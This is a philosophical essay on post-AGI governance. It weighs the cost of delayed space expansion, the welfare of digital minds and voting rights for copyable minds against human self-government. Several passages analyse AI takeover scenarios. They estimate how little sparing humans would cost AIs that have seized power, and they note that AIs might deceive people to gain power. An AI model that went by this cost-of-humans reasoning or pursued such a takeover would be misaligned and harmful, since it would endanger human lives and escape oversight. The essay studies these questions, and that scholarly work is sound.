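In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Shulman says that capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would give this earthbound economy about a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 AI minds that run as efficiently as a human brain. He describes waste heat as the hardest limit to get around, because it would eventually make Earth too hot for humans and other animals. That would put pressure on industry to move into space.

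A custodian could decide for itself how hot Earth may get and which land to build on. Self-governing humans might set a much lower limit, or refuse altogether. The resulting delay depends on whether they restrict the size of the guarantor's industry or its growth.

Limiting the guarantor's size loses surprisingly few galaxies. Suppose industry doubles every year and humans keep 99% of it for themselves. The guarantor's 1% needs 6.6 doublings to make up the difference. If it can grow in space, this takes under seven years and loses 20 galaxies. Slowing its growth loses more. If permits stretch each doubling from one year to two, ten doublings take ten extra years, which loses 30 galaxies. Banning machines from leaving Earth amounts to a veto over departures, so it loses just as many galaxies as a veto would.

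Shulman doubts that restrictions would hold everywhere. He grants that New York and San Francisco have made housing several times more expensive by limiting construction. But a country that allowed the machines could multiply its income a hundredfold and perhaps gain military dominance, and he expects somewhere like the United Arab Emirates to allow them. The guarantor would need only one willing country. A guarantee of self-government that let each nation decide for itself might therefore cause less delay than one that gave the decision to a world parliament.

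In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that AIs whose aims conflict with their developers' have seized power and begun expanding their industry. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this delay probably accounts for the largest share of the resources the AIs would give up by doing so.

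Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth itself would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. At Ord's rate, a billionth is just under seven years. Keeping humans only as uploads, digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth, or two and a half days. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and he doesn't derive the figures, but they agree with the rough calculations above.

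Greenblatt's figures also help separate the two guarantees. On these figures, keeping people alive in a shelter while boiling the oceans would delay an AI by under a month. Keeping Earth intact for a self-governing population could add up to seven years to that delay. If the custodian would have preserved Earth anyway, self-government adds only the time lost to human decisions about land, power and permits, which Greenblatt does not estimate.

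A reader's comment on Greenblatt's notes shows how easy it is to underestimate the loss from even a short delay. The commenter imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills, gains 10 points if humans get a star to use as they like, and gains 1,000 if it uses the star itself. Such an AI would never give humans a star. The commenter thinks it would still slow its industry to avoid killing 8 billion people, since 8 billion points is more than the solar system is worth to it. But 8 billion points equals the value of 8 million stars, and the AI would lose that many in 28 minutes of delay, so it would not wait a month to spare humans, let alone wait for a parliament to debate.

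Two of Greenblatt's exceptions could greatly increase what the guarantor loses in the early phase. One is impatience, because an AI that cares far more about the present than the distant future might regard a month's delay as worse than losing a millionth of everything, which is 80,000 times the loss from a month's delay at Ord's rate.

The other is an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate. Suppose two rivals of equal size double their industry every year and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one stops for a year to keep a promise to respect human decisions, it ends up half as big as the other, and its share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of the universe, although the world as a whole loses at most 3 galaxies. The large loss disappears if the same promise binds both rivals.

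### The argument over the Sun

In 2025, LessWrong readers argued about dismantling the Sun in the comments on an essay that treats it as a store of mass-energy for computers. According to the essay, somebody will probably dismantle the Sun within 10,000 years.

One reader was baffled that people so casually discussed dismantling the Sun within a few years. He expected that under any even vaguely democratic system, most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and having children there, and would never vote for the dismantling.

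Another replied that leaving the Sun alone was horrifying too. He estimated that a two-year delay would put 0.00000004% of the universe, or 200 galaxies and 80 trillion stars, out of reach.

The percentage is about right, but the number of galaxies is too high. The percentage equals a fraction of 4×10^-10, which is 8 galaxies out of 20 billion. Ord's rate of 3 a year gives 6. A figure of 200 would require 500 billion galaxies, which is close to the number in the observable universe, so the reader may have included galaxies that are no longer reachable. If each galaxy has 400 billion stars, as Ord's totals imply, 8 galaxies contain about 3 trillion stars, not 80 trillion.

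The correction doesn't settle the dispute, since 8 galaxies are still an enormous amount of matter. A third reader objected to the word "lost" because nobody is using those galaxies, reaching them would take billions of years, and nobody knows whether humanity will exist by then or in what form. This objection has some force against people who value the galaxies for what they themselves could do with them, but less against those who think a good life matters equally whenever and wherever it happens.

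It is also doubtful that sparing the Sun would cause the two-year delay. One reader pointed out that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as it gives off in 20 million years, although its heat already supplies half of this. Armstrong and Sandberg's launches to other galaxies need at most six hours of sunlight, so a guarantor in a hurry would send its probes first and deal with the Sun later. Unless the launches need the Sun's matter, reserving the Sun would give up a few milliseconds' worth of resources and cause no delay. The reader who brought up democracy argued similarly that by the time humans had agreed to dismantle the Sun, industry could already be established at Alpha Centauri, or could be using a thousandth of the Sun's mass without anyone on Earth noticing.

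Postponing the decision uses up some of the Sun. Another reader observed that a civilisation that stores the Sun's matter can change its mind later, but nobody can recover what has burned. But the Sun turns only about 7×10^-14 of its mass into light each year.

Readers also disagreed about whether a vote should decide the matter. One argued that majorities have often opposed things that turned out well, such as genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and that uninformed people should not be able to block such projects. This is an argument for custody, at least on this question. Its strength depends on what the vote would delay, and a vote to keep the Sun would delay very little.

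As a compromise, engineers could also remove two-thirds of the Sun's mass for builders to use, leaving humans a red dwarf able to burn for trillions of years. They would then move Earth's orbit or use mirrors to keep the planet bright enough.

### Safety before speed

On a scale-sensitive view, a loss of 3 galaxies a year might seem to justify almost any hurry. Bostrom considers this argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has 10^13 stars, and that the energy of each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second. He also assumes that running a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, so each star could run 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer a second by his rounding. Even with biological humans, at 10 billion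 per star, the loss is over 10 trillion lives a second.

Bostrom measures the loss from delay by the starlight that goes unused, while Ord measures it by the galaxies that move out of reach. Adding the two measures together can count the same loss twice, because the starlight of an unreachable galaxy also goes unused.

Bostrom emphasizes how much delay loses, but he concludes that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. An existential risk threatens the whole future because it could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently destroy most of its potential. He estimates that reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures imply that an even longer delay would be worthwhile, since the affectable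 universe takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1%.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by the research group Forethought, quotes Nick Bostrom's conclusion that for utilitarians of this kind, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". The same reasoning applies to smaller gains. Ord notes that a year's delay is worth accepting if it improves either the chance of a successful departure or what a civilisation goes on to do in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

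A scale-sensitive critic of self-government therefore needs to show how it affects the chance of losing everything, because that matters more than how long it delays expansion. Suppose human control delays expansion by a century. The delay loses 1.5×10^-8 of the potential, and the guarantee makes up for this if it lowers the chance of losing everything by one in 67 million. If it raises that chance by more than one in 67 million, the added risk does more damage than the delay. On this view, a permanent human veto would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would cut off nearly all of the potential.

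Bostrom's conclusion holds for people who want to maximise total well-being. He also considers a view that counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of them will live long enough to use distant galaxies, losing the galaxies does not harm them. Speed can still matter a great deal to them, because people die of old age while waiting for better medicine. The delay that matters on this view is in developing technology on Earth, and a guarantor could leave humans in charge without causing such a delay if it shared its medicine.

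If some people now alive might live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, they would have a personal reason to want expansion to start soon and to want it to be safe. Bostrom thinks that even a 1% chance of such a life could be worth a lot, provided that extra resources keep making such people better off.

### Waiting on purpose

Some people would delay space settlement even if nothing forced them to. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends looking for ways to postpone large-scale mining and settlement in space, for two reasons. First, a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could have a billion times as much energy as Earth gets from the Sun, and could turn a brief lead in technology into permanent dominance without using force. Second, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how people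 first divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

The restrictions could be treaties, national laws or norms. Forethought suggests that some might take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. The second rule would permit telescopes but not the probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

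80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that if rival groups rush to settle space with few rules, humanity could find it much harder to agree on anything afterwards, including a ban on a dangerous weapon or time to reflect before taking steps that are hard to reverse. Ships that have already left would presumably be the hardest to bring under such an agreement.

Waiting would lose little, on Ord's figures. Forethought favours laws and institutions that expire unless people renew them, for example after 20 years. A 20-year moratorium on leaving the solar system would put 60 galaxies out of reach, or 3×10^-9 of the total. Renewing it every 20 years for a thousand years would raise the loss to 1.5×10^-7. The greater danger is that a temporary ban becomes permanent through habit. An expiry date makes this less likely because somebody has to vote for each extension.

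Delay is risky while countries are competing. Forethought acknowledges that if the United States slows its AI development, China might speed up and try to overtake it. It is more hopeful about slowing physical industry, because power stations and factories are visible and take longer to build, which lets each side check what the other is doing. It estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed resources in space would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion for as long as it lasted.

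Some of the waiting might happen under custody too. If a custodian would have spent 50 years studying where to send its probes, a human veto during those same 50 years would add no delay. A 60-year veto would add ten years of delay, which means losing 30 galaxies.

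## Count the welfare that digital minds would forgo

Sunlight and galaxies matter morally because of what somebody could do with them, and digital minds might get far more well-being out of them than humans do. Bostrom estimates that one star could support 10^25 minds, which works out to 40 watts per mind if the star is as bright as the Sun. At that rate, the sunlight that reaches Earth could run 4.5×10^15 minds, or 450,000 for each of ten billion people.

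Counting the digital minds that the lost sunlight could have powered measures the same loss in a different unit. That loss is a cost of self-government only if a custodian would not have kept Earth sunlit anyway.

### Getting more from the same light

Shulman and Bostrom start from the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, so utilitarians seem bound to sacrifice everybody to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build such beings, which they call super-beneficiaries, and they list nine ways to do it. Their argument rests mostly on easy copying, a low cost of living, speed and a wider range of pleasure.

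With cheap copying, a handful of digital minds could become billions within a fraction of a human lifetime. Owners would keep buying hardware as long as each new mind earned enough to pay for it. Competition could then push wages down to what a digital mind needs to keep running, which may be too little for a human to live on. Owners might also delete older minds to run newer versions. Shulman and Bostrom think minds that die young, when they could have lived much longer, might have an especially strong claim to resources.

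But copying digital minds doesn't by itself reduce the resources needed for each unit of well-being. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that larger numbers raise the total well-being of digital minds but not the well-being each one gets from a unit of resources. For example, a million copies that each use 40 watts need 40 million watts in total.

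Digital minds need fewer resources for well-being than humans do, because they need no housing or transport and don't suffer from disease, pollution or old age. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. According to the forum essay, they offer little evidence for a gap between the resources needed to sustain a human and a digital mind. The gap in energy use depends on what is counted. A human body uses 100 watts, only two and a half times the 40 watts Bostrom gives for a digital mind, but growing one person's food takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight, which is 250 times as much.

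The speed of digital minds mainly affects who benefits. A digital mind that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could fit a thousand years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's argument that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, at least up to speeds well beyond ours. Each year of experience therefore uses about the same resources at high speed as at low speed. But a digital mind that already exists could use a fortune to live those thousand years itself within a year, which a human heir couldn't do.

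Pleasure is the most speculative of the four. People enjoy food less as they get full, and they get bored of anything they repeat. Engineers could loosen these limits in digital minds, and might even create pleasures that no human brain can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that natural selection favoured stronger pains than pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much. A designer could make a digital mind's pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

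The forum essay gives two reasons to doubt this. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and do nothing else. It may also be wrong to suppose that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's. A commenter replies that engineers could start with a digital copy of a human brain and make a series of changes, each meant to intensify its experiences. That would at least give people something familiar to compare with.

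| Route | More well-being per watt? | Does it depend on consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copying | No, but many more minds | Only if well-being does |
| Low cost of living | Yes | Only if well-being does |
| Speed | Hardly, but much more life for each mind | Only if well-being does |
| Wider range of pleasure | Yes | Always |

Some philosophers hold that a being fares well when it gets what it wants. On that view, the first three routes could work for minds that feel nothing. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a machine can have preferences without being conscious, and that designers could give it preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a red button at least once. Many people would doubt that Earth's sunlight should go to pressing buttons for machines without feelings. If well-being requires consciousness and no digital mind is ever conscious,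 the welfare forgone is zero.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now and the requirements for having welfare as controversial. These doubts lower the expected loss proportionally. But even if digital minds have only a 1% chance of being conscious, Earth's sunlight could support an expected 4.5×10^13 conscious minds, or 4,500 per person.

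### Two million galaxies for ten billion people

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources. The rating of the first policy in the table assumes that digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources as humans do.

| Policy | For a total utilitarian | For ordinary human interests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to humans | About 0.1% of the best | The best |
| 100% to super-beneficiaries | The best | Humans get nothing |
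| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps over 90% of the best |

A total utilitarian judges a world by the sum of well-being in it. Humans do well under the third policy because the total number of galaxies is so large. Their two million galaxies contain at least 10^17 stars, or ten million for each of ten billion people.

Shulman and Bostrom don't derive the 90%, as the forum essay notes, but a rough calculation comes close to it. It assumes that every tenfold increase in energy above 10 kilowatts improves a person's life by the same amount. All the starlight within reach would give each of ten billion people 4×10^36 watts, which is 32.6 tenfold increases above 10 kilowatts. A ten-thousandth of the starlight would give them four fewer increases, or 88% of the benefit.

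Other assumptions give very different answers. Humans lose nothing by taking 0.01% if resources stop mattering to people beyond some level that a few stars could supply, but they lose nearly everything if well-being rises in proportion to resources. The forum essay finds some tension with "Astronomical Waste", where Bostrom suggests that people might discover far better ways of living that use a lot of resources. The calculation also holds the population at ten billion, but a self-governing people might choose to have many more children.

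None of the three policies settles who governs, so the loss from self-government is only the part of the humans' share that a custodian would have used for something else. Even that may overstate the loss, since people who governed two million galaxies could run digital minds there themselves, although they might treat those minds badly.

### A small share of an enormous total

At 40 watts each, 0.01% of the starlight within reach would power about 10^41 digital minds at a time. A critic who cares about scale can say that the world is giving up 10^31 good lives for every living human, and that this loss is just as large when described as one part in ten thousand. Häggström raised the same kind of objection to Bostrom's Milky Way preserve. The critic's arithmetic is correct, so anyone replying has to question whether the total is all that matters.

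One reply appeals to moral uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks total utilitarianism is probably right but gives some credence to a view on which human interests come first. They could score each policy under each view as a percentage of the best possible outcome, then weight the scores by how likely they think each view is. Giving everything to super-beneficiaries scores 100% on the first view and zero on the second, while the compromise scores 99.99% and perhaps 90%. The compromise scores higher overall if they think the second view has more than about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being right.

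That result depends on the scoring. If the person compares lives across the two views, 10^41 digital minds outweigh ten billion humans even if total utilitarianism has only a 1 in 10^30 chance of being right. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some ways of handling uncertainty lead to this conclusion, but they think it more plausible to set aside at least something for existing humans. Scoring by shares seems more reasonable, because otherwise a view with large enough numbers prevails however unlikely it is.

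A different defence appeals to duties to existing people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about making existing people happy, not about creating more happy people. If he is right, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a digital mind that never exists loses nothing. If creating such minds would harm people now alive, we may even have a duty not to create them.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view implausibly implies that we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. The forum essay argues that they reject too much, since one can deny that creating happy people is good in itself without claiming that an action is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Shulman and Bostrom also mention weaker versions that give existing people extra weight but still allow some reason to create new ones.

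The defence stops working once digital minds exist. Existing super-beneficiaries are people to whom others can have duties, and their speed lets each of them gain a great deal from extra resources. If the guarantor's civilisation already consists of digital minds, reserving resources for humans could deprive some of those minds. A lasting defence of the reserve needs a reason to keep resources for humans even when existing digital minds would gain more from them.

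### Counting groups as well as individuals

In *Group prioritarianism*, the philosopher Frank Hong (2024) offers such a reason. He tries to justify keeping humanity by appealing only to well-being. He starts with a principle called Beneficent Replacement, under which a population improves if ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the well-being of a happy human, replace that human. Anyone who accepts the principle can apply it to one human after another, improving the world at each step, until no humans are left.

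That principle holds under most theories of what makes a population good, including those that maximise total or average well-being. Ordinary prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of everyone's well-being, but it still favours the super-beneficiaries over the humans. A human with a well-being of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while ten super-beneficiaries with 100 each add 10 × √100, or 100.

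Hong applies the same curve to groups. He first adds up the well-being of all humans and of all super-beneficiaries, and then gives each group's total a diminishing weight:

overall good = g(human well-being) + g(super-beneficiary well-being)

Here the function g rises more slowly as well-being increases. Once the super-beneficiaries' total is enormous, ten more of them add very little, while one more human adds a good deal to the humans' small total, so at some point replacing another human with ten super-beneficiaries makes the world worse.

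Hong motivates this with cases in which people seem to care about groups. In one, developers could destroy the last polar bear habitat to build a shopping mall. The mall would benefit a thousand humans and produce more well-being than the bears would lose, but many people would still think that building it is worse. Hong explains this intuition as a concern for fairness to the bears as a group.

How much humans should get depends on the curve:

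| Function g | Efficiency of super-beneficiaries compared with humans | Best share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Square root | 10,000 times | 0.01% |
| Logarithm | Any | 50% |
| Power of 0.9 | 1,000 times | 10^-27 |

With a square root, the best human share is 1 ÷ (1 + efficiency), so an efficiency of 10,000 happens to give Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01%. Hong reports the results for the square root and the logarithm, and the last row follows from his formula. Even 10^-27 of the starlight within reach is more than 200 times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

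The theory supports giving humans a share more firmly than it supports ruling out their extinction. If we take the square root of each group's well-being and assume an efficiency of 1,000, removing every human and giving their 0.1% to the super-beneficiaries lowers the overall good by only 0.05%. Using a logarithm instead makes extinction unacceptable, because the logarithm of a group's well-being falls without limit as that well-being approaches zero. We can't tell from the polar bear case which curve to use, so the theory doesn't yield a firm number.

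The result also depends on how the groups are drawn. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and it favours replacing humans with digital minds if the two form one group. Hong suggests separating groups by features that help explain large differences in well-being, which would put humans and super-beneficiaries in different groups. But digital minds could also differ greatly from one another. If they formed 99 groups, humans would get 1% under the logarithm instead of half.

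Hong adds that creating a new group makes the world neither better nor worse, so nobody has a reason to create super-beneficiaries, although once they exist, wiping out humanity would be bad. He admits the awkward consequence that forming a new group by oppressing people wouldn't make the world worse either. He also assumes for the sake of argument that AI can have well-being, and notes that some philosophers doubt whether more years of subjective experience would mean more of it.

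The theory can justify giving humans resources, but it doesn't determine who should control those resources. An outcome in which a custodian spends 0.1% of everything on happy humans would score as well as one in which equally happy humans govern themselves. The case for self-government therefore needs other support, such as evidence that people live better when they decide for themselves.

### Outvoted in their own territory

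Self-government creates conflicts with digital minds over power. Under a custodian, neither humans nor digital minds can outvote anyone. In a self-governing reserve, digital minds might live alongside humans as administrators, assistants or uploaded relatives, and might ask for an equal say.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend testing any arrangement against two principles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed in 2014. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same status if they differ only in how they came into existence. An uploaded human who thinks and feels exactly as before therefore keeps the status of a human, and a second copy of the upload has that status too.

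The principles are weaker than their names suggest. The forum essay observes that someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious could accept the first principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. The principles also don't protect humans from claims by minds that differ from humans in relevant ways and have greater needs or higher status.

Voting is the hardest case. If one digital mind copies itself every day and all its copies do the same, they will outnumber ten billion people after 34 days. With equal votes, they could then control taxes, benefits and property law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same objection to "one AI instance, one vote", which would give most political power to the AIs that copy themselves fastest.

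Counting the voters could also be impossible. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) observe that digital minds might split into many duplicates, merge again or restore an earlier copy, so there may be no clear answer to how many persons there are. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) mentions copies that lie dormant and wake occasionally.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. A voter who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, and nobody would need to decide whether they were one person or a thousand. The rule passes Shulman and Bostrom's test if we would also impose it on humans who could duplicate themselves, and we probably would.

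The rule is harder to reconcile with the second principle. A copy gets a thousandth of a vote because of how it came into existence, while a human child with the same abilities grows up to have a whole one. The rule is defensible only if equal moral status doesn't require equal voting power. It also doesn't determine what share of a vote to give a mind that a company designs from scratch, because no voter has split to produce it.

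A flat ban on digital voters is simpler but does more harm to those it excludes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an AI called Emma whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She has to live under laws and economic rules but can't vote, own property or make contracts, and her developer doesn't let her express political opinions. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement. If Emma does think and feel like a human, refusing her a vote because she runs on a computer violates the first principle.

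### Political claims without feelings

Doubts about consciousness may not remove the political problem. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being needs no feelings to be a person in the political sense. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens count as free and equal because they have two capacities. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an AI without feelings could have both, although they don't believe any current system does.

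If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, a digital mind could have a claim to a vote even if it added nothing to the welfare forgone. An estimate that multiplies every loss by the chance that digital minds are conscious would then leave out part of the political loss. Many philosophers would reply that nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing, so being left out can't harm it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that a state shouldn't have to inspect its citizens' inner lives before it respects their claims.

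Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't conclude that artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as humans. Rawls assumed that people have roughly equal power and need to cooperate because resources are limited. Minds that can copy themselves and live for as long as they have electricity may not meet those conditions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live as two peoples under something like international law, and whether individuals could move from one constitution to the other.

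The two-peoples arrangement suits a reserve well. Digital minds outside it would govern themselves and have no vote on what humans do inside, much as Canadians have no vote in France. The arrangement doesn't settle the status of digital minds who live in the reserve. Denying them a vote there would be easier to justify if they could move somewhere they did have one.

Economic rights are another possibility. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. Rights like these don't include a vote, but digital minds who owned most of the reserve might not need one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that giving AIs more freedom could speed up the loss of human control, but that denying it could give them more reason to deceive people and try to take power.

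According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny legal personhood to AI systems. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) predicts that disagreement about AI consciousness will be deep and hard to resolve, and recommends continuing public deliberation. In a self-governing reserve, humans would debate and decide whether digital minds count, even though they would have an interest in concluding that digital minds don't.

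### A basic income for anyone who can copy themselves

Suppose Earth's ten billion people divide the sunlight that reaches the planet equally, as a basic income. Each person gets 18 million watts. If digital minds are entitled to the same share, every new copy reduces everyone's income. After 44 doublings, a single digital mind would become about 18 trillion, and each resident would get 10,000 watts, just enough to feed a human on plants. Further copying would starve the humans, but digital minds could live on as little as 40 watts each.

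Shulman and Bostrom point out that basing payments on benefit instead would be no better for humans. Money that buys one more day of life for a human might buy a year for a digital mind, so the digital mind would get the money.

According to the forum essay, they worry too much about equal payments. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others don't, and few consider this unfair to everyone else. By the same reasoning, humans could receive more because they need more. Neither principle forbids this, since a human who needs food and a digital mind that needs 40 watts differ in their needs as well as in what they are made of and where they came from.

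Payments according to need would be affordable at first, because feeding ten billion people takes only 0.06% of Earth's sunlight and digital minds could live on the rest. Once they were using all of it, however, each new copy would have to take its 40 watts from somebody. Payments according to need therefore only postpone the problem, and the reserve eventually has to limit copying.

Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that humans could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. A society with a welfare system would soon restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to put up enough money for each child's needs. If those rules would be fair to humans, similar rules could be fair to digital minds.

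The second rule seems better for a reserve. If residents had to provide for offspring from their own 18 million watts, a human could support 1,800 children and a digital mind 450,000 copies, and nobody else would receive less. This satisfies the two principles because the same rule would apply to humans and digital minds. On a scale-sensitive view, it would also lose less than a fixed quota would, because residents could choose to give nearly all their light to digital minds. The drawback is that a copy with only 40 watts could never support a copy of its own.

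A custodian could impose the same limits. The added risk of self-government is that human voters might choose worse ones, either by allowing unlimited copying and starving as a result, or by banning digital minds altogether.

### Minds designed to agree

Digital minds outside the reserve would be far more numerous and powerful than the humans in it, so a lasting guarantee needs their support. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same. They compare humans to other minorities that societies protect at some expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

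Designing digital minds to be content without a vote may be unfair even if the result is fair. Most people would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes so that their child would be content without a vote. If a digital mind would have the same functionality and experience as that child, it has the same status under the two principles, and the same objection applies to designing it that way.

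Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. First, parents can leave a child's character to nature, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences. Second, an engineered child might have buried desires that conflict with the engineered one, whereas a designer might give a digital mind a single, harmonious set. The second difference answers worries about inner conflict. The first is a weaker defense of designing preferences, because having to choose somebody's preferences doesn't make every choice acceptable.

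Philosophers disagree about a more extreme case, designing minds that want to serve. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that giving AIs with moral status such desires would violate their autonomy. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that creating such minds is permissible. Accepting a human reserve would restrict a digital mind much less than servitude would, since the mind could live as it liked almost anywhere else in the universe. Bales's argument is more relevant to a mind designed to live in the reserve, work for humans and never want a vote.

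Designing digital minds to consent also makes real consent hard to recognise. *Futures with Digital Minds* accepts that some digital minds might have no interest in politics, but says companies may have strong reasons to train them not to claim rights. Asking the minds wouldn't settle whether they lacked interest or had been trained not to claim rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which have no say in being bred for rapid growth.

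A survival guarantee could also need designed consent, because digital minds would have to go on wanting humans to exist. Self-government also requires them to accept human authority over a territory. Bostrom's farming parents respect their child's autonomy by not using the serum. Humans who want a guarantor to respect their autonomy in the same way would be asking it to use something like the serum on everyone else.

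### Never creating them

None of these conflicts would arise if nobody made such minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013) that there could be "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary persons. He thinks creating them would be bad and that we should avoid risking it. Part of his worry is that post-persons might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for large benefits to themselves, even outside emergencies.

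Agar argued against human enhancement in his 2010 book, and Shulman and Bostrom apply a similar argument to super-beneficiaries. Once such beings exist, they might have a stronger claim than humans to almost everything, which gives humans a reason to oppose their creation. The two arguments differ slightly, because a super-beneficiary may benefit more than a human from the same resources without having a higher status.

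Critics accept that post-persons are possible but question whether creating them would be wrong. Douglas defends the claim in his title, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012). *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons. Human interests can give humans a reason not to create rivals, but that reason is unlikely to persuade someone who counts everyone's interests equally. For a total utilitarian, never creating super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe.

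A version of the proposal has reached politics. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which opposes both legal personhood for AI systems and designing them "such that they deserve personhood".

If the guarantor already consists of digital minds, Agar's advice can no longer be followed everywhere. Humans could still follow it inside the reserve by banning the creation of digital minds there. They would then have no digital voters or claimants, but they would forgo all the digital minds that Earth's sunlight could have powered.

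## Count the harms that could not be stopped

Humans who govern themselves might ban digital minds, but they might also create some and torture them. If someone in the reserve tormented a digital mind, beat a child or planned a massacre, a custodian could step in, whereas a guarantor of self-government may do so only where its promise allows. Here too, only the harm beyond what would occur under custody counts, and that depends on the custodian. A careless one might prevent little abuse. One with odd values might do harm of its own, for example by altering people until they stopped objecting to anything, and self-government could then lead to less harm than custody. The estimates below assume that the custodian stops all abuse, so they give the most harm that self-government could add.

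### What humans do now

Humans already govern themselves with no custodian above them, so current rates of killing give a first idea of the harm. The global homicide rate in 2024 was 5.1 per 100,000 people, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), or about 418,000 victims in a population of 8.2 billion. The Statistics Division puts women at 20% of all victims, which implies about 84,000 female victims. A separate estimate in UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025) implies a similar number, about 83,000, because it found that partners or relatives killed about 50,000 women and girls that year, 60% of all female homicide victims.

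War and other organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's summary of its conflict data (*UCDP*, 2026). About 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence (attacks on civilians by governments or armed groups). The homicide and war figures may overlap slightly because the UN's definition of homicide includes killings by terrorists (Our World in Data, 2026).

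| Harm | Year | Number | Number at the same rate among ten billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 2024 | 418,000 | 510,000 |
| War and other organised violence | 2025 | 244,600 | 298,000 |
| Land animals slaughtered for food | 2024 | 87.9 billion | 107 billion |
| Farmed fish and other aquatic animals | 2024 | 103 million tonnes | 126 million tonnes |

Self-government doesn't have to be this violent. The homicide rate is 0.9 per 100,000 in eastern and south-eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and humans govern both regions. Among ten billion people, those rates would mean 90,000 and 1.9 million victims a year. The estimate therefore varies about twentyfold depending on how well people govern themselves.

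A custodian couldn't prevent all of these deaths without going into people's homes. Partners and relatives commit almost 60% of the killings of women and 11% of the killings of men, or about a fifth of all homicides. If the custodian only kept armies apart and patrolled the streets, most of these killings would still happen, and self-government would add less harm than the table suggests.

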